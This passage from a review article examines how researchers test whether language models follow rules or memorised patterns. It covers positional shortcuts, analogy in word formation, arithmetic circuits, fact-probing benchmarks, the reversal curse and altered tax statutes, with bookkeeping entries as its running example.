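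Chan and colleagues then looked for the same phases in OLMo-2, a family of released models trained without the added sentences. The versions with 1 billion and 7 billion weights never learned to compare countries by area. The 13-billion version began to do so after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion version after about 400 billion. The smallest model's score fell from 67 percent after 5 billion tokens to 44 percent, below chance, after about 700 billion.

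The largest model was strongly biased by position on some questions. After 84 billion tokens of training, when asked which of two people was born more recently, it chose the person named second in 72.5 percent of pairs, whichever order the names came in. By the end of training, it compared 78 percent of country pairs correctly in both orders. But when asked which of two universities had more students, it still chose the one named first in 37 percent of pairs, regardless of order.

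The researchers couldn't vary the training data of these large models, so only the small models provide evidence that data causes the phases. The models also had to answer immediately. A current chatbot can write down both areas before comparing them, which gives it another way to avoid the shortcut.

Position is a much better cue in bookkeeping, where accountants conventionally write the debit lines of a journal entry first. Suppose the first account is the debit in 99 percent of the entries in the training text. A model that guesses whether an account is a debit or a credit has an average loss of 0.69 nats, while a model that uses only position has a loss of 0.056. Learning the actual rule could reduce the loss by at most another 0.056, less than a tenth of the reduction from using position. A large body of well-formatted entries may therefore teach the rule less effectively than a smaller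 body of explanations and corrected mistakes.

### Rules, analogies and mixtures

A learner can also answer new cases correctly by analogy, treating each one like the remembered examples it resembles. Linguists have long debated whether people form words by rule or by analogy, and the English past tense became the standard example. In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland published a network that learned past tenses from examples. *Exemplars in Disguise* (Houghton and Kapatsinski, 2026) explains that the same connections held both the regular pattern and the peculiarities of individual verbs, with no clear boundary between them. Others defended a dual mechanism, in which a rule adds "-ed" to regular verbs while memory and analogy supply forms like "took".

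Fully regular patterns can't show whether a model uses rules or analogies, because both predict the same answers. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies how English turns adjectives into nouns with "-ity" or "-ness". Adjectives in "-able" usually take "-ity" and those in "-ish" take "-ness", but those in "-ive" and "-ous" vary. The researchers invented 50 adjectives for each of the four adjective endings, checked that none appeared in the public training text of GPT-J, an older model, and then tested the model on them.

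They also built simpler models from the same text to compare with GPT-J. Rule models extract patterns in word endings and apply the most reliable one that fits. Similarity models store known adjectives and treat a new word like those it most resembles. The two types matched GPT-J equally well on the regular endings. For "-ous", the best similarity model agreed with 70 percent of GPT-J's choices and the best rule model with 66 percent. For "-ive", the figures were 69 and 66 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

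The explanations can make different predictions, as they do for the invented word "pepulative". The rule models predict "pepulativity", which matches the pattern in most similar words. Among adjectives in "-lative", 88 form a noun in "-ity" and 27 form one in "-ness". However, "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" only 26 times. A similarity model that counts every occurrence predicts "pepulativeness", and so did GPT-J.

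Hofmann and colleagues also tested real words. They argue that if a rule produces all regular nouns, a model should be as confident about rare nouns as about common ones. GPT-J was more confident about the common ones for every ending, and they concluded that it handles none of the endings by rule. That conclusion is too strong, because a network could have a rule and also memorize common words, and both would make the same answer more likely. The result is better evidence against a strict dual mechanism, in which regular words are not stored individually.

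People's choices in the study best fitted a similarity model that counts each different word once, however common it is. GPT-J and GPT-4 depended more on the total number of occurrences. For accounting, this suggests that one very common account could have too much influence on how a model treats unfamiliar accounts with similar names. For example, "customer deposits", money that customers have paid in advance, is a liability, but its name resembles "bank deposits", an asset. *MORFES* (2026), a test of Greek word forms, cites related evidence that models asked to inflect an invented word tend to give the form of a common real word instead.

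Models may also need cues from meaning to extend a grammatical pattern. Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, taught people and small language models the invented verb "blorked" using only active sentences, then tested them on passive ones. In one experiment, the verb's subjects were always white things and its objects always red things, a restriction that no English verb has. People did about as well on passive sentences as on active ones, but every model did worse on the passive ones.

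In another experiment, the verbs took people as subjects and drinks as objects, as "sip" does. Some models, including BERT and a version of Llama with 1 billion weights, now had no difficulty with the passive. Wilson and Frank conclude that these models extend the pattern by analogy with verbs of similar meaning. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the researchers excluded 16 of the 56 participants in the first experiment, mostly for failing to learn the active pattern. None of the models had more than 2.8 billion weights, and larger ones may do better. An accounting model with the same limitation would record a new kind of asset correctly only if it resembled a familiar one.

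The order in which a network learns things may look like better evidence of abstraction. Jian and Manning reported in 2026 that GPT-2 began to distinguish classes of verbs, such as verbs of giving and verbs of motion, about 50 training steps before it distinguished verbs within a class. They took this as a sign that abstraction comes first. Houghton and Kapatsinski produced the same order with learners that cannot form abstractions at all. Each learner keeps separate counts for every verb and estimates the probability of a following word as

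(count + k) / (n + kV)

where *n* is the number of words seen after that verb, *V* is the size of the vocabulary and *k* controls how cautious the learner is. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words and *k* = 0.01, a single sighting raises the estimate from 0.001 to about 0.09. With *k* = 1, the same sighting raises it only to about 0.002.

Differences between individual verbs appeared first in at least about 98 percent of runs with *k* at 0.1 or below, but differences between classes appeared first in 70 percent of runs with *k* at 1. A learner with the higher *k* barely reacts to single examples, so the first differences to appear are those that all the verbs in a class share. The order of learning therefore shows how strongly a learner reacts to single examples, but it is weak evidence of whether the learner has formed an abstraction.

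These learners share no information between verbs, so they could not predict a combination they had never seen. The left-out strings and country pairs in the experiments above are therefore better evidence of generalisation. They don't rule out analogy, since a similarity model can also handle new cases.

Houghton and Kapatsinski also doubt that rules and examples are separate inside a network. Learning which words follow "give" includes learning what "give" has in common with "sell", and the same weights hold both. If they are right, the question of whether a model "has the debit rule" may have no definite answer. Testers can still check which features of a transaction change the model's answer, and whether they are the ones that matter to an accountant.

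### German articles and the problem of shared words

Researchers can also look for the rule in the model's weights. In the study of German articles, Drechsel and colleagues compared two hypotheses: that a model memorises which articles go with particular contexts, or that it follows a rule, representing gender and case and using them to choose the article.

The researchers hid the article in a sentence and calculated one gradient that would make the correct article more likely and another that would make a chosen wrong article more likely. They used gradients from many such sentences to train a small network, called GRADIEND, to find a single direction of weight change for one swap, such as *der* to *die* in one combination of gender and case. They then moved the model's weights in that direction, keeping at least 99 percent of the model's score on a general language test, and measured how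 the probabilities of the articles changed.

In one experiment on GermanBERT, researchers trained a swap from *der* to *die* for feminine nouns in the genitive, the case for possession. The swap raised the probability of *die* by 1.85 percentage points in those sentences, by 1.40 points for feminine indirect objects, and by 0.66 points for masculine subjects. Most changes in the study were smaller than one point. The researchers also compared the 1,000 weights that each swap affected most. The highest overlap averaged between 75 and 90 percent across the six models for swaps between the same two articles, compared with an average of 39 percent for control swaps between different articles.

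Drechsel and colleagues rejected a purely rule-based account because of this spillover, but a model that identified gender and case perfectly could show it too. Feminine possessives, feminine indirect objects and masculine subjects all take *der*, so the model probably uses many of the same weights in the last steps of producing the word. Changing those weights to favour *die* would affect all three.

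The control swaps don't exclude this explanation, because they use different output words as well as different grammatical combinations. GRADIEND's training doesn't exclude it either. The researchers trained it to produce no change when given sentences from other combinations, but a change learned from the target sentences could still affect the others. Changing only the earlier layers would be more informative, as would checking whether the swap also affects *der* when it is a relative pronoun meaning "who". An equally large effect on the pronoun would be evidence for the shared-word explanation.

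The researchers found that some changes followed the grammar and others followed the shared articles. The largest model, a Llama with 3.2 billion weights, did not show the clearest form of spillover, which may mean that larger models rely less on memorisation. That comparison is uncertain because German articles depend on a noun that comes later, and models like Llama process text from left to right. The researchers had to add a separate classifier so that the model could use the noun.

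The same method would be even harder to interpret for debits and credits. Five account types and two directions of change make ten combinations, which share only two possible answers. A weight change that replaced "debit" with "credit" for increases in assets would probably also affect increases in expenses and decreases in liabilities, even if the model had identified every account type correctly.

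### How models add numbers

Accounting also requires correct amounts, and researchers disagree about how models do arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that they use a "bag of heuristics", meaning many neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern. One neuron in the paper favours results between 4 and 6. To add 38 and 27, such a model might combine a neuron that favours results in the sixties with one that favours results ending in 5. Together they would favour 65, although neither neuron performs addition.

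In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a more compact procedure in the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. When asked which month comes six months after August, for example, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. It uses the same 28 neurons in one layer for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

These neurons represent a number *n* by its position on several circles, at an angle of

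2πn / T

where the period *T* is how far one can count before returning to the same point. With a period of 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 share a position, so this circle gives the last digit. A circle with a period of 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and one with a period of 100 gives a rough idea of size. Separate groups of neurons calculate the sum on circles with different periods.

To test whether the model uses this procedure, the researchers copied part of its internal activity from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem. In over 60 percent of cases, the model gave the sum from the month question, such as 14, or that number plus 100. Even when the model had answered the month question incorrectly, the copied activity gave the correct sum in 63 percent of cases. For example, when asked for the month twenty months after October, the model could calculate 30 internally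 but fail to convert it into June.

The two accounts are closer than they seem. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 4 looks like a heuristic when studied alone, but it can be one part of a procedure that covers every last digit. The practical question is whether the parts cover all the cases. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* argues that the shared circuit is a reason to trust Llama on sums it hasn't seen, as long as the circuit still controls the answers.

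The evidence for this covers a limited range, since the ordinary sums used numbers only up to 100, far smaller than the amounts in most company accounts. Changing the model's answers also required amplifying the circular features tenfold, so other parts of the network probably contribute. Llama did poorly when asked to do modular arithmetic explicitly, although questions about months and weekdays require the same kind of calculation.

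Llama's mistakes with months probably have a parallel in accounting, where a model could calculate the right amount and then use it in the wrong place. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) cites evidence that models solving word problems represent the operation they need before they calculate, so an error could arise at either stage. Suppose a van cost 20,000 and has depreciated by 4,000 a year for two years. A model that reports the van's remaining value as 8,000 has calculated the total depreciation correctly but has not subtracted it from the cost. Testers can distinguish this mistake from a multiplication error by asking for the total depreciation and the remaining value separately.

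## Asking for a fact in several ways

The single correct answer about a delivery van had three possible explanations. Testers therefore ask for the same fact in several formats and wordings, repeat each question, and record how often the model is right and how often its answers agree. This works best for facts such as dates and thresholds.

### Setting up the questions

The tester first states the fact precisely enough that a question about it has only one correct answer. For example, companies had to apply IFRS 16, the international standard on leases, to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2019. "When did IFRS 16 come in?" is a poor question, because the standard-setter published it in January 2016 and companies could adopt it early. A question about a tax threshold needs a country and a year. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,150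 facts from Wikipedia. It includes only facts that don't change over time, and excludes a fact if any question about it had more than one answer.

The next choice is the format. Each one gives a model some way to be right without having stored the fact.

| Format | Example | How a model can be right without the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the blank | IFRS 16 applies to years beginning on or after 1 January ___ | The wording, or the most common answer, suggests the missing word |
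| Multiple choice | 2016, 2018, 2019 or 2023? | A blind guess works one time in four, and more often if some options are implausible |
| True or false | Companies had to apply IFRS 16 from 1 January 2019 | A blind guess works half the time, and a habit of agreeing passes every true statement |
| Free answer | From what date did companies have to apply IFRS 16? | A plausible guess is right, or a lenient grader accepts it |

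The wrong options in the multiple-choice example are all real dates in the history of accounting standards. The standard-setter published IFRS 16 in 2016, new standards on revenue and financial instruments took effect in 2018, and one on insurance followed in 2023. If the options were 1974, 1988, 2019 and 2051, a model could choose correctly by knowing only that the standard is fairly recent. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) also used wrong options that were correct for something else in their data.

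The tester then rewords the question. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) includes instructions for doing this automatically, for example by changing the grammar, using a different question word or shortening the question. It also includes a separate check that both versions have the same answer. The facts of the case stay the same, and changing them is a separate test.

Finally, the tester asks each version several times. Chatbots usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can produce different answers. Calderon and colleagues collected eight answers to every question and required more than half of the gradable ones to be correct.

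### From filling blanks to measuring consistency

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced LAMA, the first widely used test of this kind, in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* They mainly studied BERT, an early Google model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. For each type of fact, such as a person's birthplace, they wrote one template, filled in a name, and hid the answer, as in "Dante was born in ___". The model ranked about 21,000 possible words, and they counted a fact as known if the right one came first. Answers had to be a single token, which excluded many names and most amounts of money.

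Petroni and colleagues noted that a different template sometimes worked better, and argued that their scores were therefore a lower bound on what a model had learned. But the scores could also be too high, because some blanks are easy to guess; an Italian-sounding name, for example, makes an Italian birthplace likely. Other researchers later removed the easy questions, and *CoLAKE* (2020) reports that BERT's score then fell from 32.5 to 23.3 percent on the broadest set of facts, and from 11.4 to 5.7 percent on places and dates of birth and death. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) describes another check, which adds a misleading word to a question that BERT had answered correctly, as in "Talk? Birds can ___".

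Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) tested models with several wordings of each fact instead of a single template in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. Their test, ParaRel, has 328 templates for 38 types of fact. For example, "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___" test the same fact. They defined consistency as the share of pairs of templates for the same fact that get the same answer from a model, whether or not that answer is correct.

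The larger version of BERT got 48.1 percent of facts right with the original LAMA wording, and its answers agreed for 61.1 percent of pairs of wordings. It got 65.7 percent right with at least one wording, but only 29.5 percent with every wording. The share of facts counted as learned therefore depends on whether the model must answer correctly for one wording or for all of them.

Once models could follow instructions, researchers mostly replaced blanks with direct questions. Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, a test with ten questions per fact. Two supply the Wikipedia passage that leads up to the fact, four ask for the fact without the passage, and four are multiple-choice. In 104 statistical comparisons across 13 models, the researchers found no significant difference between questions worded like the source and questions in more natural language.

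Current models seem much less sensitive to wording than BERT was. However, the comparisons measured overall performance, which would not change if rewording corrected some answers and made an equal number of others wrong. A tester who cares about one particular standard still has to reword the question.

### Recognition comes before recall

Models can often confirm a fact before they can produce it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tracked this gap during training. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten differently worded sentences about each. They trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion weights on these sentences. The models were a smaller and a larger version each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2.

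The researchers tested recall ("What is the cure?") and recognition ("Is Hoibalbali the cure?") after each pass through the training sentences. The recognition score was the average of how often a model accepted the right answer and how often it rejected a wrong one. The training text contained no questions of either kind.

Recognition developed before recall in all four model families. For a while, models were well above chance at judging answers they almost never produced. More training usually closed this gap, though never completely in the smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss fell smoothly throughout, so a developer watching only the loss would not have seen the gap open or close. When training continued on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher score.

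Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested commercial models on real facts that differ in how much people write about them: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. For basketball games from 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50 percent of the time. It accepted the right score 80 percent of the time and rejected a wrong one 88 percent of the time, for an average accuracy of 84 percent.

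These figures exaggerate the gap, because it is much easier to guess a yes-or-no answer than a basketball score. If a model recognises a fraction *k* of the scores and guesses evenly on the rest, its recognition score is

k + (1 − k) / 2

For a recognition score of 0.84, *k* is 0.68. This is still well above 0.50, but the gap shrinks from 34 points to 18.

A model can also recognize a new fact while still accepting the outdated one. When the researchers retrained their models with a new answer to an old question, the models produced the new answer instead of the old one. However, they accepted both when asked to judge each answer separately. Nothing in the new text stated that the old answer was wrong. Commercial models had a milder form of this problem with the weekly American song chart. They wrongly accepted a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later more often than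 they accepted a random song from the top ten. Tax thresholds also change regularly, and few documents state that last year's figure no longer applies. A tester should therefore include the previous year's threshold among the false statements.

Calderon and colleagues found a related gap between what models had stored and what they could recall. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. By that measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. When the models had to answer immediately, without the passage, they failed on 26 to 34 percent. The standard was strict, since a model had to pass all four questions on a fact.

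Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 percent of facts from the most-visited pages and 94.5 percent from the least-visited. Of the facts it had stored, it could recall 84.6 percent from the most-visited pages but only 63.3 percent from the least-visited. Some of the obscure facts that Li's models failed to recall may therefore have been stored. This evidence is indirect, because Wikipedia facts are relatively prominent and the introductory passage may have helped a model guess.

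Calderon and colleagues found that letting a model reason before it answered recovered 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts that the reasoning models had failed to recall directly. Davidson and colleagues found that greater reasoning effort made little difference to recall. The two results may be compatible, because Calderon and colleagues compared reasoning with none, while Davidson and colleagues compared different amounts of it. A model also has little to reason from when it needs a basketball score. The reasoning setting therefore affects what a test measures. With reasoning turned on, a score measures what the model can retrieve with effort, and perhaps what it can infer.

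### Right once and right every time

A model may also produce a fact in only some of its answers. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) gives the example of a model that answers "Seattle" when asked for the capital of Washington state, while "Olympia" still has a high probability. If a model gives the right answer with probability *p*, and its answers are independent, then in *n* attempts

p(right at least once) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

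p(right every time) = pⁿ

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) tested whether a model's occasional right answers reflect something it has stored. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, they asked a Llama model with 8 billion weights for the code numbers of 800 medical terms. They counted the model as having latent knowledge of a code if it gave that code correctly at least once in 50 attempts. They then trained the model on all 800 codes. It learned the codes it had latent knowledge of after an average of 2.9 passes through the data, and the others after 11.4. The occasional right answers were therefore a sign of something stored in the weights.

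This test works because the codes are hard to guess. The medical vocabulary has almost 19,000 of them, so 50 random guesses would include the right one less than 1 percent of the time. But if a model has stored nothing about an accounting standard and picks at random among ten plausible years for it, the first formula gives a 99.5 percent chance that it names the right year at least once in 50 attempts.

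A model's failure to produce a fact, even in many attempts, is imperfect evidence that it hasn't stored the fact. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They also trained a classifier to score possible answers using the models' internal activity. For 9 percent of the questions, the model never produced the right answer, yet the classifier ranked it above every wrong answer the model had given.

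Users usually care more about whether a model is right every time than whether it is right once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single attempt. When success had to be consistent across repeated attempts and variants, the average fell to 85.8 percent, with a range from 80.5 to 92.4.

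The second formula predicts much of that fall. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time. The lower score shows how misleading a single-attempt score can be for someone who plans to ask thousands of questions, but it doesn't by itself show that small changes in a question confuse the models. The exam is weaker evidence about stored facts, because 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and the researchers chose starting questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong.

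### Asking in reverse

Asking for a fact in the opposite direction is a much harder test than rewording it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities. Some put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and others put the name first. Each group contained 30 facts, with each fact worded in 30 ways that kept the name and description in the same order.

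The researchers then gave the model each description and asked for the name. It was right 96.7 percent of the time when the training text put the description first, but almost never when the text put the name first. In those cases, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training text.

Next-token training explains much of this, because a sentence that begins with "Uriah Hawthorne" trains the model to predict the composition from the name, but not the reverse.

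Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It named a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but named the celebrity when given the parent only 33 percent of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This is weaker evidence than the first experiment because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the training text gave the parent first or the child first, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid questions about private individuals.

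The failure almost disappears when the facts are in the prompt. When Lampinen and colleagues put all the statements about the invented celebrities in Gemini 1.5 Flash's prompt, it answered the reversed questions almost perfectly. After ordinary training on the same statements, it got almost none right. The model could evidently reverse a statement in its prompt, but the training had not stored the fact in a form it could use in both directions.

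Training on both orders also helps. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports that this made accuracy nearly identical in the two directions. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write reversed versions of the training statements, and adding these to the training data brought results close to those obtained when the facts were in the prompt. They also found that models given ordinary training answered reversed questions better than chance when the facts formed a connected structure, such as a classification of animals, probably because related statements provided another way to reach the answer.

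Another remedy is to hide parts of each sentence during training and have the model fill them in. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that a version of BERT trained this way answered 86.4 percent of the reversed celebrity questions correctly. When the names were never hidden during training, it scored zero. The model seems to have stored the two directions as separate entries, so correct answers in both directions are not good evidence that it learned a single fact it can use flexibly.

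The effect is smaller in current models. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5, when it answered immediately, recalled 82.9 percent of stored facts in the original direction and 74 percent in reverse. Reasoning cut the difference from about 9 points to 2. Reversed multiple-choice questions were no harder than the originals for any of the 13 models, so the remaining problem mostly affects recall.

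A reversed question has to be valid. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that swapping the two halves of a statement doesn't always produce a statement that follows from it. "What does IFRS 16 cover?" can be reversed to "Which international standard covers leases?" But although an increase in an asset is a debit, a debit may instead record an expense or the repayment of a loan, so a model is correct not to reverse the debit rule.

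### How these tests mislead

Guessing inflates multiple-choice scores unless the tester corrects for it. A model that had stored 47 percent of the answers and guessed the rest would score 60 percent on questions with four options. The position of the right answer can also distort the score, as it might with the OLMo-2 model that kept choosing whichever person came second. Calderon and colleagues shuffled the options so that the correct answer appeared in each position exactly twice over eight attempts. A model that always chose the first option would then score 25 percent. True-or-false tests need a similar balance of true and false statements, with a separate score for each, because some models tend to answer "yes".

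When a model refuses some questions, its accuracy depends on whether the tester counts the refusals. Suppose a model answers only 10 of 100 questions and gets 9 right. Its accuracy is 90 percent on the questions it answered, but 9 percent on all the questions. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 Nano, a small model, refused most questions that asked it to produce lesser-known facts, but answered when it only had to judge a statement. A comparison of recall and recognition in that model would therefore partly measure how often it refuses each kind of question.

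A grader can be too strict or too lenient. A program that looks for an exact match would mark "NYC" wrong if the expected answer were "New York City", which is why Gekhman and colleagues used a language model as the grader. But a language model might accept "2019" as the date for IFRS 16, when a company whose financial year starts in July needs to know that the rule applies to years *beginning* on or after 1 January 2019. Calderon and colleagues put partly correct answers in a separate category, and two different grading models agreed on 98.2 percent of the answers. This shows that the grading was stable, but both models could still be lenient in the same way. Before seeing any answers, the tester should decide how exact they must be.

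A model can answer consistently without knowing the fact. Elazar and colleagues tested a baseline that always gave the most common answer for each type of fact, and it was 100 percent consistent but only 23.1 percent accurate. For facts that BERT got wrong under every wording, its answers still agreed on 48.1 percent of pairs of wordings. Asking a second model helps only partly, because models can be wrong about the same things. On share-index values, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were each right more than 90 percent of the time, but Davidson and colleagues found that both were wrong together more than twice as often as chance would predict. If most of the training text gives last year's tax threshold, several models may repeat it under every wording, so the tester has to check the answer against the tax authority's figure.

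## Changing the case to separate a rule from a remembered pattern

To find out whether a model applies a rule, a tester has to change the transaction and check that the answer changes only when it should. Rewording the question isn't enough, because a model that has only memorized that buying a van means debiting Vehicles can pass every reworded version.

### How to vary a case

The tester starts with a case that the model gets right, such as the company that pays 20,000 in cash for a delivery van. The tester then writes new versions of the case and works out the correct entry for each before running the model. Some changes should not affect the choice of accounts, such as a new company name, a new amount, or mentioning the cash before the van. Others should, such as selling the van instead of buying it. Finally, the tester changes the convention, for example by stating that debits and credits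 swap places throughout the exercise. Bookkeeping works equally well with the two swapped, so this version still has one correct answer.

| New version | Correct entry | Model that remembers the exercise | Model that links "bought" with a debit and "cash" with a credit | Model that applies the general rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another company buys a van for 23,750 | Debit Vehicles, credit Cash | May fail, or answer 20,000 | Correct | Correct |
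| The company sells the van for cash, at its value in the books | Debit Cash, credit Vehicles | Debits Vehicles | Credits Cash | Correct |
| The company buys the van, with debits and credits swapped | Credit Vehicles, debit Cash | Gives the usual entry | Gives the usual entry | Correct, if it can set the usual rule aside |

Changing the name and amount in a question can expose a memorised solution, but it doesn't distinguish a surface pattern from a rule. Asking about selling a van instead of buying one does, unless the model has also memorised a textbook exercise about a sale. A rarer transaction is a better test, such as a company giving a van to a supplier to settle a debt equal to the van's book value. The correct entry debits the liability and credits Vehicles, and the question contains neither "bought" nor "cash".

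Each edit that changes the correct answer needs to be paired with a similar edit that doesn't. *HOLogicBench* (2026) does this for 250 law and finance cases. It keeps the rules fixed and edits a single fact in each case, once so that the correct decision changes and once so that it stays the same. A model that never changes its answer gets every edit of the second kind right and every edit of the first kind wrong, for an average of 50 percent. It scores zero if the tester gives credit only when both answers are right.

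In accounting, a tiny edit can break a rule. In an example from *FinRule-Bench* (2026), assets of 42,448 equal the sum of liabilities (35,451), equity (6,975) and mezzanine equity (22), a class between liabilities and equity. Raising the assets to 42,449 makes the two sides unequal. A model that has learned what a balanced statement looks like, but doesn't add up the figures, will miss the error.

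### New names and numbers

Researchers often vary cases with templates. They replace the names and numbers in a worked problem with blanks, then fill the blanks with new values and recalculate the answer. GSM-Symbolic does this for 100 short arithmetic problems. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous subjects, with 12 questions each. It uses ten invented versions of each text, with new people, companies, places, dates and amounts.

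The new values had to keep the text coherent. If a passage reported fourteen casualties, of whom nine were injured and five died, the new numbers also had to add up. A tester who changes a set of accounts has the same problem, because a new inventory figure also changes total assets and perhaps profit. Automated drafts still need checking. An AI system wrote the questions and answers, and people had to correct almost half of them.

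All nine models did worse on the invented texts when a question required reasoning and its answer depended on the replaced details. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, lost 4.8 points on arithmetic, 4.8 on dates and durations, and 11.3 on other inferences. The largest drop for any model and type of question was 15.7 points. However, when the models got a question about an invented text wrong, they rarely gave the real-world answer. If they had been reciting stored answers, they should often have answered "1969" to questions about an invented space programme.

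Familiarity seems to help in some way less direct than recalling memorised answers. GPT-OSS-20B lost 7.0 points both on reasoning questions overall and on questions whose answers appeared word for word in the text. Invented names may be harder to keep track of. A lower score after renaming is therefore weak evidence of memorised answers unless the tester includes a few simple look-up questions and the score on those drops less.

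The comparison also has to use matched pairs. Tighidet and colleagues point out that an earlier benchmark, CofCa, asked different questions about its real and invented texts. The gap between its results on the two could exist only because one set of questions was harder.

### Invented statutes and altered tax law

Tax law is like accounting in that its rules are conventions and its answers are amounts that a program can check. Most of the research uses a dataset called SARA. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) describes it as containing nine edited sections of the American tax code and 376 short cases, some of which ask for the tax due and others whether a statement about the case is true. SARA also includes its statutes and cases in Prolog, a logic programming language, so a tester can change a rule and compute the new answer exactly.

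The edited statutes in the SARA dataset differ from real law. OpenAI missed this difference when it demonstrated GPT-4 on a tax question from SARA, according to *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023). The dataset's answer, 10,598 dollars, is correct under SARA's statutes but wrong under actual law. A tester therefore has to decide which rules apply before marking answers.

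*Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) tested whether GPT-3 could judge 100 SARA statements as true or false, half of which were true. GPT-3 scored at most 71 percent with the relevant statute in the prompt. When the statute was removed from that prompt, it scored 38 percent, below chance, although it could identify eight of the nine sections when shown their text. With ten worked examples in the prompt, it scored 57 percent with or without the statute, so it made little use of the statute's text in that set-up.

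The researchers then wrote statutes with made-up words so that GPT-3 could not rely on memory. One defines a "rolang" as any "soultratessly" or any "parkinse", then defines each of those by two more words. GPT-3 was told that Alexis was a "portle", which is a kind of parkinse, and was asked whether the subsection on soultratesslies applied to her. It wrongly answered yes. It was right 78 percent of the time on the simplest statutes and often less on more complicated ones. These scores are historical. Within months, *BLT* (2023) tested GPT-4 on longer legal texts, both invented and real, and found that accuracy fell as the text grew.

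More recent models do much better on SARA itself. *Solving Versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) tested six models on 91 of its tax calculations. Four came within 10 percent of the correct amount in 89 to 97 percent of cases. The other two, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so in only 30 and 18 percent, but they answered without reasoning step by step. In another study, GPT-5.2 with a medium reasoning setting gave the exact amount in 73 percent of cases. Testers comparing models on altered rules have to hold the reasoning setting constant, or differences in how much the models reason will look like differences in knowledge.

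The other study, *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026), has the most detailed current results on altered rules. Its new versions of SARA paraphrase the cases, change amounts by up to 30 percent, change numbers in the statutes, or change both amounts and statutes. The models always had the applicable statutes in the prompt. The table gives average scores for 12 models. For the last two columns, the models only translated each case into Prolog, and a program then applied the rules.

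| Version | Judging statements that involve numbers | Calculating the exact tax | Judging, with a program | Calculating, with a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 58% | 94% | 83% |
| New amounts | 83% | 53% | 95% | 79% |
| Changed statutes | 83% | 56% | 94% | 80% |
| Both changed | 78% | 50% | 92% | 80% |

Paraphrasing made almost no difference, lowering the average score on statements without numbers from 89 to 88 percent. Changing both the amounts and the statutes lowered GPT-5's score at judging statements from 98 to 73 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 99 to 75. Kordjamshidi and colleagues conclude that exposure to SARA during training had inflated the original scores.

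The results support a weaker conclusion. In the versions with new amounts, the false statements gave a tax figure only 1 to 5 percent away from the correct one. A model that estimates the tax roughly could have done well on the original statements and badly on these without having memorised anything. Translating the case into Prolog doesn't rule this out, because a program that calculates the tax exactly can tell close figures apart.

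The calculation task avoids the problem because it offers no figure to accept or reject, and scores dropped less on it. GPT-5 fell from 80 percent to 74 percent with both changes. With about 100 cases, the standard error of a single score is around 4 points, so that drop could be due to chance. The average drop of 8 or 9 points across models is more convincing, although some of it may be due to harder arithmetic.

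If the models were relying on tax law learned in training, changing the statutes should have reduced performance more than changing the amounts. In the calculation task, it reduced performance slightly less. However, most of the changes to the statutes were small numerical ones, and a rule that contradicts a familiar principle might reduce performance more.

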